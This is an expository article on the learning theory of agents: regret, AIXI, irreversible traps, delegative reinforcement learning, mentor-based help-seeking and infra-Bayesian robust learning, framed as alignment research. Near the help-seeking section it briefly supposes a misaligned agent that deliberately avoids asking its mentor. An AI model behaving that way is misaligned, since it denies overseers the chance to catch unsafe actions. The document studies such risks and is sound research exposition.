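# Open problems in the learning theory of agents, and why they matter for AI alignment

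## Agents, environments and regret: the background

Researchers in agent foundations try to state mathematically what an agent is, what it can learn, and what its goals refer to. The field developed within AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, who founded one of the field's main programmes, informally defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is in, and uses those models to make long-term plans for reaching its goals. The definition covers people and possible aliens as well as machines. Stating it mathematically requires a few concepts, mostly from statistics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward.

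### Policies and environments

In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which may include a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation for every history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history.

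An environment in this sense can have a memory of any length, like a chess opponent who remembers a game from ten years ago. Much of the theory deals with a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. For example, a cleaning robot might have a battery that is either charged or flat. Cleaning on a charged battery earns 1 and flattens the battery with probability 0.1. Cleaning on a flat battery earns nothing, and recharging takes one round and earns nothing. How the battery went flat has no effect on what happens next. The best policy is to clean when charged and recharge when flat, which earns an average of 10 in every 11 rounds, while a robot that never recharges earns only about 10 in total.

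A utility function assigns a number to each whole history. In reinforcement learning, that number is usually the total reward, often with later rewards counted for less. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by each history's probability under that policy.

### Regret

An agent that knew its environment would only have to calculate. A learner does not know it, and starts instead from a hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible. The usual measure of how well it learns is regret, the reward it loses for not having known the truth from the start:

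regret after T rounds = (expected reward of the best policy for the true environment) − (expected reward of the learner's policy in that environment)

The smallest interesting case is the two-armed bandit, an MDP with one state and two actions. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and the learner does not know which is which. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that knew the better action would collect 6,000 on average. A learner that chose at random every round would collect 5,000 on average, a regret of 1,000.

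The learner could also try each option 100 times and then stay with whichever gave a reward more often. It loses 0.2 on average each time it tries the worse option, or 20 over the 100 tries. In about one game in 500, the worse option does better in the trial by luck, and the learner then loses 0.2 on average in each of the remaining 9,800 rounds. This adds about 4 when averaged over all games, so the regret is about 24, or 0.0024 per round.

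Theorists want sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. A fixed trial of 100 tries does not achieve this. Over a million rounds, the same one-in-500 chance of a mistake would add about 400 to the regret on average. With 250 tries of each option, the chance of a mistake falls to a few in a million and the regret comes to about 50, roughly double the earlier figure for a hundred times as many rounds. If the two payoffs may be arbitrarily close together, the best possible worst-case bound is weaker and grows with the square root of the number of rounds, which is still sublinear.

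A hypothesis class is learnable if a single policy achieves sublinear regret in every environment of the class. Bandits are an easy case because a bad choice lowers the reward only in that round. When some action has irreversible consequences, such a policy may not exist, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the right behaviour in these environments as a big open question.

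### Doing well on average and doing well everywhere

A Bayesian learner adds a prior to its hypothesis class, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any data come in. After each observation, it multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights. In the bandit above, suppose the odds start even. Each payout from the first option multiplies the odds in that option's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

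A policy is Bayes-optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward, averaged over the prior. Here the Bayes-optimal policy plays whichever option currently looks better. On average, it makes 12 or 13 wrong choices and loses about 2.5 in total, however long the game runs. It beats the 100-try learner because it uses the knowledge that only two hypotheses are possible.

A frequentist guarantee means that the learner does well in every environment in the class, including those it considers unlikely. A Bayes-optimal policy may not have this guarantee. Suppose the learner knows that the first option always gives a reward of 0.5. It believes the second option's average reward is almost certainly 0.4, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that it is 0.6. Trying the second option once lowers the expected reward by about 0.1, while the expected gain from trying it is at most 0.1 × 10,000 × one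 millionth, or 0.001, over 10,000 rounds. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore never tries the second option. If that option's average reward is in fact 0.6, the learner never discovers this and earns about 1,000 less than it would have by always choosing it.

In this example, a longer game would solve the problem, because with a billion rounds ahead the same calculation favours trying. A longer game would not help if one try could ruin everything. Kosoy emphasises frequentist guarantees because we only ever observe one universe, and good average performance across many imaginary universes does not explain why an agent should succeed in ours.

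### From simplicity to AIXI

A learner meant to work in any world needs a very large class of hypotheses and a principled way to weight them. The usual proposal is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, which favors simpler explanations.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million digits of 0101... have low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will print it. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

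However, no program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings for the first with complexity above a million bits, and print that string. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million bits.

Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into a prior in the 1960s. Feed a universal computer, one that can run any program, with random bits from a fair coin. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so a program ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as likely. The Solomonoff prior probability of some data is the chance that the computer's output begins with those data:

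M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, the learner compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1). This works well if the data come from a computable source, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. The source is then one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is its complexity. The mixture therefore gives the data at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the source gives them. Even over an infinite future, the learner's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor that knows the source by at most about K bits. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states the result in terms of mistakes. If a predictor that knows the source makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term of the order of √E.

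Solomonoff's learner only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter made it act, and called the result AIXI. Each program now reads the agent's actions and writes back observations and rewards, so that it stands for an environment. In every round AIXI discards the programs whose output contradicts the history so far and weights each survivor by its length, as before. Then it looks ahead. For each action open to it, it averages over what the surviving programs predict would follow, on the assumption that it will again choose the best action at each later step. It takes the action with the highest average total reward, receives a new observation, and starts again. In one line:

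AIXI = the policy π that maximises the sum over programs q of 2^(−length of q) × V(π, q)

where V(π, q) is the total reward, usually discounted, that π earns in the environment q. AIXI is thus the Bayes-optimal policy for a Solomonoff prior over environments.

Nobody can build AIXI, because its prior is uncomputable and it also requires an enormous search through possible futures. *On the Computability of AIXI* presents it as a proposed answer to the theoretical question of how one could, in principle, solve problems as different as predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting. AIXI is appealing as a starting point because it is a complete definition. Every part of the informal idea of an agent (models, learning, simplicity, planning, goals) has a formal counterpart in it, so a critic can point to the exact part that fails.

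*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines whether any agent can eventually behave optimally in every computable environment. The strong standard requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable to shrink to zero, while the weak standard requires this only of the gap's average over time. The paper proves that no agent meets the strong standard. An agent can never be sure that a long-neglected action has not become the best one, so it must keep exploring, which repeatedly lowers its expected reward below the best achievable. Agents that meet the weak standard exist for some ways of discounting future rewards, but they are uncomputable. Even the strong standard does not penalize an early mistake with permanent effects, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation.

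### Where the field came from

Much of the early work was done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on the dangers of AI from 2000 onwards. Its first research agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, rested on the claim that building an aligned system smarter than humans requires theory beyond what is needed to build a misaligned one. In May 2016 MIRI put half of its research team on a second agenda, closer to the machine learning of the day (MIRI, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the second agenda's eight research areas, grouped around the two obstacles of giving a system the right objective and avoiding harm when the objective is slightly wrong.

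Two texts from 2018 gave the field most of its current vocabulary. In "Embedded Agency", Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI started from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* contrasts the parts of their argument with AIXI, which never changes, cannot be divided into parts, and has no comparable agent in its environment. The other text was Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, restated at length in 2023. Kosoy told Petillo that the programme starts from AIXI and classical reinforcement learning theory and looks for what they are missing. MIRI later turned to public outreach and policy because it believed too little time remained to develop the theory.

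The field is still small. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy, describes a two-person laboratory, Kosoy and Alex Appel, that spends about $400,000 a year. Kosoy sought funding for a third researcher but raised none. In 2025, Kosoy announced two new papers from the programme. Notices on Dellago's page at LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appears, announce a new organisation called AIXI Labs and invite applications to a five-day conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026.

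Kosoy and others connect the theory to alignment because they hope to prove, within a mathematical model, that a particular AI design is aligned. The only remaining doubt would then be whether the model's assumptions hold. They also think experiments alone cannot show whether a system that behaves well today will still behave well at a new scale or in a new domain.

The 2023 restatement names five key problems, each of them a gap in AIXI or in what anyone can prove about it:

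1. Computational limits: AIXI is uncomputable, and versions that cap the running time of its programs are usually still far too expensive to run.
2. Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does well on average over its prior, but no satisfactory theorem promises that it does well in the one world it inhabits, which may not even be among its hypotheses (learning theorists call such a case nonrealizable).
3. Value ontology: AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, whereas a person can care about how many people have malaria without ever seeing them.
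4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI calls a theory simple if a short program predicts the agent's own inputs, whereas a physicist calls a theory simple if its equations for particles and fields are short.
5. Descriptive agent theory: AIXI is an account of how an ideal agent would act, and offers little help in telling which real systems are agents or what they want.

Kosoy deliberately left expected utility off the list. Critics often object that people do not behave as if they maximised anything, but Kosoy wants a better alternative, or a concrete problem that expected utility cannot handle, before giving it up.

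## Irreversible mistakes and what trial and error can learn

A bandit learner can try every action because a bad choice only lowers its reward for one round, but many real mistakes do lasting harm. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

Learning theorists call an action or state of this kind a trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps precisely for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The definition uses the best average reward per round that any policy could earn from the current state over a very long future. An action is safe if it leaves this average unchanged, and it enters a trap if it lowers the average. When the cleaning robot lets its battery go flat, it loses a round to recharging, but it can still average 10 in every 11 rounds from then on. If it drives down the stairs and breaks, the best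 it can average is 0. An action with a small chance of breaking the robot also counts as entering a trap, because it lowers the best average the robot can expect.

### Why no learner can avoid every trap

Suppose that in one environment, choosing action A in the first round earns a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and choosing action B earns 0 forever. Nothing the agent does later makes any difference. In a second environment the two actions are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and it has to choose before it has seen anything. If p is the probability that its policy chooses A, then over T rounds:

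regret in the first environment = (1 − p) × T

regret in the second environment = p × T

The regrets in the two environments add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin achieves the best worst case, with a regret of exactly T/2 in both. Because T/2 is linear in T, no policy has sublinear regret in both environments, and a hypothesis class that contains both is not learnable. AIXI's class contains both, because a short program can compute each of them. AIXI therefore has no sublinear regret bound that holds for all its hypotheses.

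A Bayesian agent still has a best choice here. If it gives the first environment a weight of 0.9, it chooses A and expects 0.9 × T. But it makes this choice from its prior alone, and experience can correct the prior only after the agent has made an irreversible mistake.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action, so as not to miss anything. This makes irreversible mistakes more likely. Suppose one action in ten is a trap and the agent acts at random in 1% of rounds. It has a one-in-1,000 chance of entering the trap in each round, and its chance of avoiding the trap for 10,000 rounds is about one in 22,000. Kosoy observes that algorithms of this type eventually enter every trap they encounter.

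Traps are especially common in environments with other agents, because other agents remember past behavior. An agent that cheats a trading partner once may never regain that partner's trust.

### How standard theory keeps traps out

Most regret theorems assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The diameter is the expected number of rounds the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The cleaning robot needs 10 rounds on average to go from charged to flat and one round to go back, so its diameter is 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mistake reduces total reward by at most about the diameter, since the agent can return to where it was. Regret bounds therefore grow with the diameter. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so these bounds no longer provide any guarantee.

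Other theorems assume that someone returns the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. Still others use a different measure of success, such as Lattimore and Hutter's asymptotic optimality, that does not count the lasting harm from past mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent stuck forever at reward 0 is a success by this standard, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

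These assumptions are reasonable for a video game but unacceptable for surgery. Developers can do some training in a simulator, but simulators leave things out, and a general-purpose agent will meet situations that nobody simulated. If it has to learn about those situations by trial and error, it can do permanent harm before learning how to avoid it. The question for safety is how else the agent could learn what to avoid.

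Traps also make planning harder. If an environment is communicating and has few states, known algorithms can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour in polynomial time. With traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's restatement of the programme. This is true even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states each. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Traps probably make planning harder because the agent can't safely explore first and plan once it knows the truth. It has to work out in advance which experiments are safe under which hypotheses, and the number of possible plans multiplies with every step.

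An NP-hard problem can still have useful approximations. Kosoy suggests looking for an efficient algorithm that is guaranteed to achieve a fraction of the Bayes-optimal policy's improvement over some baseline. Nobody has found such an algorithm yet, and the exact problem may turn out to be harder than NP, which would make one less likely to exist. Kosoy's other main hope is an agent that learns about its options by running programs, which rarely does lasting harm.

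### A reversible world can still take too long to learn

Some simple environments are hard to learn even without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows this with a password game, slightly simplified here. A terminal has a password of n bits, and in each round the agent types 0 or 1. After n digits, the terminal opens if they match the password and otherwise clears them for another attempt. Once it is open, typing 0 keeps it open and typing 1 locks it again. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each round the terminal is open, and no other reward.

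The agent can undo everything it does, and if it knew the password it could get from any state to any other in fewer than 2n rounds. The game is also simple to describe, with a Kolmogorov complexity K of about n, because the rules take a fixed number of bits and the password takes n more. But the agent can find the password only by trying the 2^n possibilities one by one.

This refutes a bound that looks very natural. K measures how much there is to learn, and the diameter D measures what a mistake costs, so one might hope for an algorithm with

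regret ≤ constant × K^α × D^β × T^δ, with δ less than 1

for some fixed exponents, ignoring logarithms. There was a precedent for this. In bandits, Russo and Van Roy had proved that regret grows only with the square root of the information to be learned.

With a 40-bit password, a trillion rounds, and the modest exponents α = β = 1 and δ = 1/2, the bound is 40 × 79 × 1,000,000, or about 3 billion, leaving out the constant and the fixed term for the rules. The agent can make 25 billion attempts, which cover 2.3% of the 1.1 trillion possible passwords. Its average regret over passwords is 990 billion, about 99% of the available reward.

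With larger exponents, the bound still fails, only at a larger n. Over 2^n rounds the agent makes at most 2^n/n attempts, so for most passwords it is still locked out at the end and its regret is close to 2^n. The bound is a power of n times 2^(δn), which is smaller than that regret for large n.

Solomonoff's predictor performs well on the same terminal. Each failed attempt adds little to its total surprise, because it assigned failure a probability close to 1. The total stays below about K bits, as the theorem guarantees. Only agents face the difficulty, because they have to find the one action that gives a reward. A bound with a factor of 2^K in place of K^α would be large enough to cover the search, but for an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that factor has about 300 digits.

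### Separating structure from luck

Kosoy's proposed repair treats the password differently from the rules of the game, because a clever learner could work out the rules from their structure, but no amount of cleverness would help with a random password. A good bound should therefore require more of the learner on the structured part than on the random part.

Algorithmic statistics, the branch of complexity theory that studies such splits, has a measure for this called sophistication. To find the sophistication of a string x, write x as the output of a program p run on an input y. The program must halt on every input, and the two parts together must be nearly the shortest possible description of x:

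length of p + length of y ≤ K(x) + c

where c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that satisfies this. A million coin flips have high complexity but almost no sophistication, because p can be the program that prints its input. In the password game, p contains the rules and y is the password.

If P is the sophistication of an environment and R = K + c − P is the number of random bits left over, the hoped-for bound is

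regret ≤ constant × P^α × 2^(ηR) × D^β × T^δ

where η is another fixed exponent. Consider an environment with 1,000 bits of structure and 10 random bits. With α = η = 1, these contribute a factor of about a million, while the crude bound has a factor of 2^1010. In the password game, nearly all the bits that vary are random, so the bound allows for the exponential search.

The same split matters when regret is averaged over a prior. If every password is a separate hypothesis, regret compares the learner with an ideal agent that knows the password. If a single hypothesis describes a terminal with a randomly drawn password, the ideal agent has to search too, and a learner that searches equally well has no regret. Each policy has the same expected reward under both descriptions, so expected reward can't be used to choose between them. Sophistication might offer a principled way to choose.

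All of this is conjecture. Nobody has proved the bound or found an algorithm that might satisfy it, and the right size of the allowance c is also an open question, though Kosoy suggests log K. Ronca and De Giacomo encountered password games in a different problem, where an agent learns an environment whose state it must infer from its history. They assumed that random behaviour has a good chance of reaching every state. Kosoy considers this assumption a useful start but clearly too narrow, since it excludes long passwords.

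### Letting an adviser act

The two-environment example is easy to solve if someone else knows which action is safe. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any round to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and the adviser's behaviour in it. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability ε. In the example, the agent delegates the first round and sees the adviser choose A. A safe adviser would never choose A in the second environment, so the agent can rule that environment out without risking the trap.

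In the general algorithm, the agent keeps a weighted list of hypotheses. At regular intervals it draws one at random according to the weights and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser. The agent updates the weights after every observation and deletes hypotheses whose weight falls too low.

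If about H future rounds matter to the agent, its regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). For H of 100 million, that means a regret of a million and 100 delegations, ignoring constant factors. Even with a mediocre adviser, the agent will approach the best possible reward, because it uses the adviser only to learn what is safe.

The constants are a serious limitation. The theorem covers only a finite number N of hypotheses, and the worst-case bound contains a factor of N^1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, the theorem guarantees nothing until H exceeds roughly 10^18.

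The assumption that the adviser never enters a trap is also strong. For example, a robot might clean a workshop under a caretaker's supervision. Each use of one solvent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the building. The caretaker does not know this and sometimes uses the solvent. When the robot sees this, it rules out every hypothesis in which the solvent is dangerous, because it assumes that the caretaker never enters a trap. If the robot then uses the solvent 1,000 times, the chance of a fire is about 63%. Kosoy's theorem does not apply, because the true combination of workshop and caretaker was never among the robot's hypotheses.

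### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that has no list of hypotheses. In each round, the agent receives a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's chance of surviving is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

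The agent must also be able to apply the mentor's answer to new situations. Plaut's assumption, local generalisation, is that if the mentor's action is right in situation x′, using it in a similar situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

This assumption is too weak on its own. The paper proves that if an agent asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. For example, suppose that situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into ten billion short sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and learning which one gives no information about any other section. With L equal to 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 5 in 100 billion. Over a trillion rounds, an agent that asks 100 million questions learns about at most 1% of the sections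 and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about half the time, and its chance of surviving all the rounds is about four in a million.

The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. One standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. In the example it is at least ten billion. If the VC dimension is finite, and situations are not too concentrated in a few places, a simple algorithm works. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, but asks for help unless it has seen the mentor take the intended action in a similar enough situation. Imitation keeps mistakes rare, and because the agent asks about unfamiliar cases, each mistake does little harm. Both the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks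 and the total extra risk of catastrophe shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states, where the agent also has to earn reward. An extra risk of r reduces reward by at most about r × T, so a risk that shrinks to zero gives sublinear regret. They believe this is the first such guarantee for such environments.

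The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions over T rounds grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, over 100 million rounds the agent asks in 1% of rounds when n = 1 and in 43% when n = 10. Getting down to 1% with n = 10 would take 10^44 rounds.

Regret here means the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's, so the guarantee still holds in the solvent case but is no longer useful. The robot asks the caretaker, learns to use the solvent as the caretaker does, and burns the building down about as often, yet its regret is close to zero. Plaut and colleagues accept this, and suggest that if no mentor is almost perfectly safe, it may be better not to deploy the system.

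The agent also has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and the theorems assume that it measures the distances between situations perfectly. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of this in CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Asking when the agent's favourite action had a low probability worked better. So did asking with a fixed chance at every step, but only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game. The results were moderate at best, in a game far simpler than a workshop.

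A misaligned agent might also choose not to ask. Plaut concedes this and intends the method for training, when the agent is still uncertain about its objective and so has a reason to ask.

### Exploring outwards from what is known to be safe

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines an approach for agents without an adviser, called the expanding safety envelope. The agent starts out knowing at least one safe action in every state it can reach by such actions. By exploring these, it may discover more safe actions, which it can then explore in turn. A robot that knows level floors are safe might learn from how its wheels grip that a gentle ramp is safe too. The aim is to match the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover to be safe in this way, which may be much worse than the best policy overall.

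This is still a research proposal. With a rich prior, the agent can never be quite certain that a new action is safe, and small doubts add up. If it is 99% sure that each of 200 new actions is safe, and the risks are independent, there is only a 13% chance that all of them are safe. Kosoy expects optimality guarantees to be intractable for agents that sometimes take such risks.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied a simpler problem in which an agent, in each round, either follows a policy it learned in training or abstains, which earns 0. Following the policy can lose any amount, and when the agent abstains, it never finds out what it would have earned. It knows how far each situation is from its training, and the expected reward cannot fall suddenly with distance. They proved that if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the agent can achieve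 sublinear regret by exploring only within a certain distance of the situations it trained on. This distance can be larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. However, this is a bandit problem, so a disaster is a very large loss in one round rather than a state the agent cannot leave.

In the solvent case, these methods protect the building only if the solvent looks unfamiliar to the robot. The robot is then cautious, and the caretaker's ignorance does not matter. If the caretaker put the solvent on the initial list of safe actions, the robot treats it as safe without checking. If the solvent is not on the list but closely resembles a harmless one, the robot wrongly judges it safe by analogy, because it assumes that rewards change gradually, an assumption that is false here.

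People often learn about traps from near misses, such as a car that stops a few centimetres short of another. No theorem yet covers this kind of learning. Plaut lists it as an open problem because all the methods above assume that similar situations carry similar risks, while a harmless near miss is almost the same situation as a crash.

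## Learning when the truth lies outside the hypotheses

More data would not have saved the robot in the solvent example, because all its hypotheses about the caretaker were wrong.

Learning theorists call a problem realizable if the learner's hypothesis class contains the true environment, and nonrealizable otherwise. Bayesian learners have strong guarantees for realizable problems. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins showing that if the prior gives the truth any positive weight and the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions eventually match the true probabilities. If the prior gives the truth no weight, the predictions may never match them.

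### Why the real world is never among the hypotheses

An agent can use a hypothesis only if it can work out what the hypothesis predicts. Since the agent has to handle many hypotheses, each one must require less computation than the agent has in total. But the real world contains the agent, the computer it runs on, and other agents that may be more complex. Working out the predictions of an exact description of that world takes more computation than the agent has.

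There is also a logical obstacle, because if an agent had a hypothesis that exactly predicted the agent's next action, the agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Solomonoff's predictor faces a version of this problem even with unlimited computing power. The predictor is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so its hypothesis class does not include a world that contains such a predictor.

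A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all directly linked to each other, or the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network of n points that are all linked to each other, for which the first function returns n and the second returns 1. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived. To escape the problem, someone would need a class of hypotheses that they could write down without already knowing the world, that a machine could feasibly learn, and that contained an exact description of the universe.

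### How a Bayesian becomes confidently wrong

Leaving the truth out of the hypotheses is sometimes harmless. Suppose a learner watches a coin and assumes that each flip has the same unknown chance of heads, independently of the others. If it starts by treating every value of that chance as equally likely, then after h heads in n flips it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the coin in fact alternates between heads and tails, this estimate settles at 1/2. The learner misses the pattern, but no hypothesis in its class would predict better.

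The learner does worse in Gelb's next example, where the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, doubling each time. After the run of 1,024 heads, the learner has seen 1,365 heads in 2,047 flips and is about 95% sure that the chance of heads is between 0.65 and 0.69. The next 2,048 flips are all tails, and for the first 683 of them the learner still considers heads more likely. By the end of that run, it is just as sure that the chance of heads is close to one third. The next 4,096 flips are all heads. With more data, the learner becomes more certain but no more accurate. Someone who expected each flip to match the last would be wrong once per run.

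### Agnostic guarantees

The usual remedy is to settle for a weaker, agnostic guarantee, under which the learner does nearly as well as the best of the hypotheses in its class, even if none of them is true. Statisticians have a mature theory of such guarantees for prediction, based on measures of simplicity such as the VC dimension.

The theory is much harder to extend to agents because their actions affect the data. A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, and can score every hypothesis on the same record. An agent sees only what followed from its own actions. To find out how well it would have done by following another hypothesis, it would have to go through a different history, in which other agents might have reacted differently.

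In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel and Kosoy (2020) reported finding few agnostic results for reinforcement learning. Even for Bayesian prediction without actions, the best result they found assumes that the world is ergodic, or roughly, that it settles into a stable long-run pattern. Kosoy said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that the universe will reach such a state only at its heat death.

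A learner with low regret on its own hypotheses may still behave absurdly outside them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with an agent whose hypotheses are all bandits. Suppose action A always earns 1 more than action B, whatever the agent observes. The agent plays B as long as its observations have followed the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 from the start, and switches to A once the pattern breaks. In any bandit with random observations, the pattern soon breaks, so the agent loses little more than 2 units of reward on average. In a world outside the hypotheses where the pattern never breaks, the agent plays B forever.

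### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. Kosoy and Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe one regularity and leave the rest of the world unspecified.

It does this with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. With only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval, such as a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.45. For an endless sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that assign it probability 1. The odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce.

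A Bayesian prior over the whole set does not express the same ignorance, because averaging the distributions produces a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can compute every hypothesis they use. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for ignorance that a person cannot or will not express as probabilities.

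When an agent chooses actions, a hypothesis gives a credal set over outcomes for each action. The simplest case is the robust bandit, in which earlier rounds have no effect on later ones.

### Choosing by the worst case

With a set of distributions, a policy no longer has a single expected reward. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the lowest one:

value of a policy = the minimum, over distributions in the credal set, of its expected reward

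The agent chooses the policy that makes this minimum highest, as if an adversary who knew the policy were choosing the distribution. Kosoy and Appel call this adversary Murphy.

Suppose one option has a mean reward somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and another has a mean of exactly 0.5. The worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, so the cautious agent takes the second option and earns 500 on average over 1,000 rounds. A Bayesian who considers every value between 0.4 and 0.9 equally likely expects 0.65 per round from the first option and takes it. On average, the Bayesian earns 400 more than the cautious agent if the mean is 0.9, and 100 less if it is 0.4.

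The infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior, which gives a weight to each credal set. Suppose it gives weight w to another hypothesis, in which the first option's mean is between 0.7 and 0.9. In an ordinary mixture, the value of the first option is then 0.7w + 0.4(1 − w), which is above 0.5 if w is more than one third. In a Knightian mixture, the agent has no weights and takes the worst case over both sets. The first option is then worth 0.4 no matter how plausible the better hypothesis seems, and the agent keeps choosing the second. Much of the dispute over whether the theory is too pessimistic is about which kind of mixture the agent should use.

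Regret is also redefined to compare the learner's worst-case reward under a hypothesis with the best worst-case reward any policy could achieve under it. A hypothesis counts as true if the real world satisfies it, so a vague hypothesis and a more precise one can both be true.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that robust bandits are always learnable. An agent can learn them by mostly playing whichever option has paid best so far and trying the others less and less often. In the example, its long-run average cannot fall below 0.5, because if the first option's average fell below that, the agent would switch to the second. If the first option pays 0.9, the agent learns this and earns more than the guaranteed minimum. Separate regret bounds describe how quickly such learners improve.

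Gelb illustrates the advantage over Bayesian choice with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A very good predictor called Omega picks one and offers a bet that pays 1.1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet does not influence the answer. Under any single distribution he holds, yes or no has a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 0.05 and accepts.

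But Omega knows the answers and how Bob would bet, and it asks a question he would get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so his true expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1, or a loss of 0.475. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega picks the question. For every way of betting, her credal set contains a distribution under which she loses on average, so she declines to bet.

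### Updating without discarding the other branch

If an agent learns from an observation in the obvious way, by updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, it may abandon a plan that it had good reason to make. An agent is dynamically consistent if, after an observation, it still wants to follow the plan it judged best beforehand.

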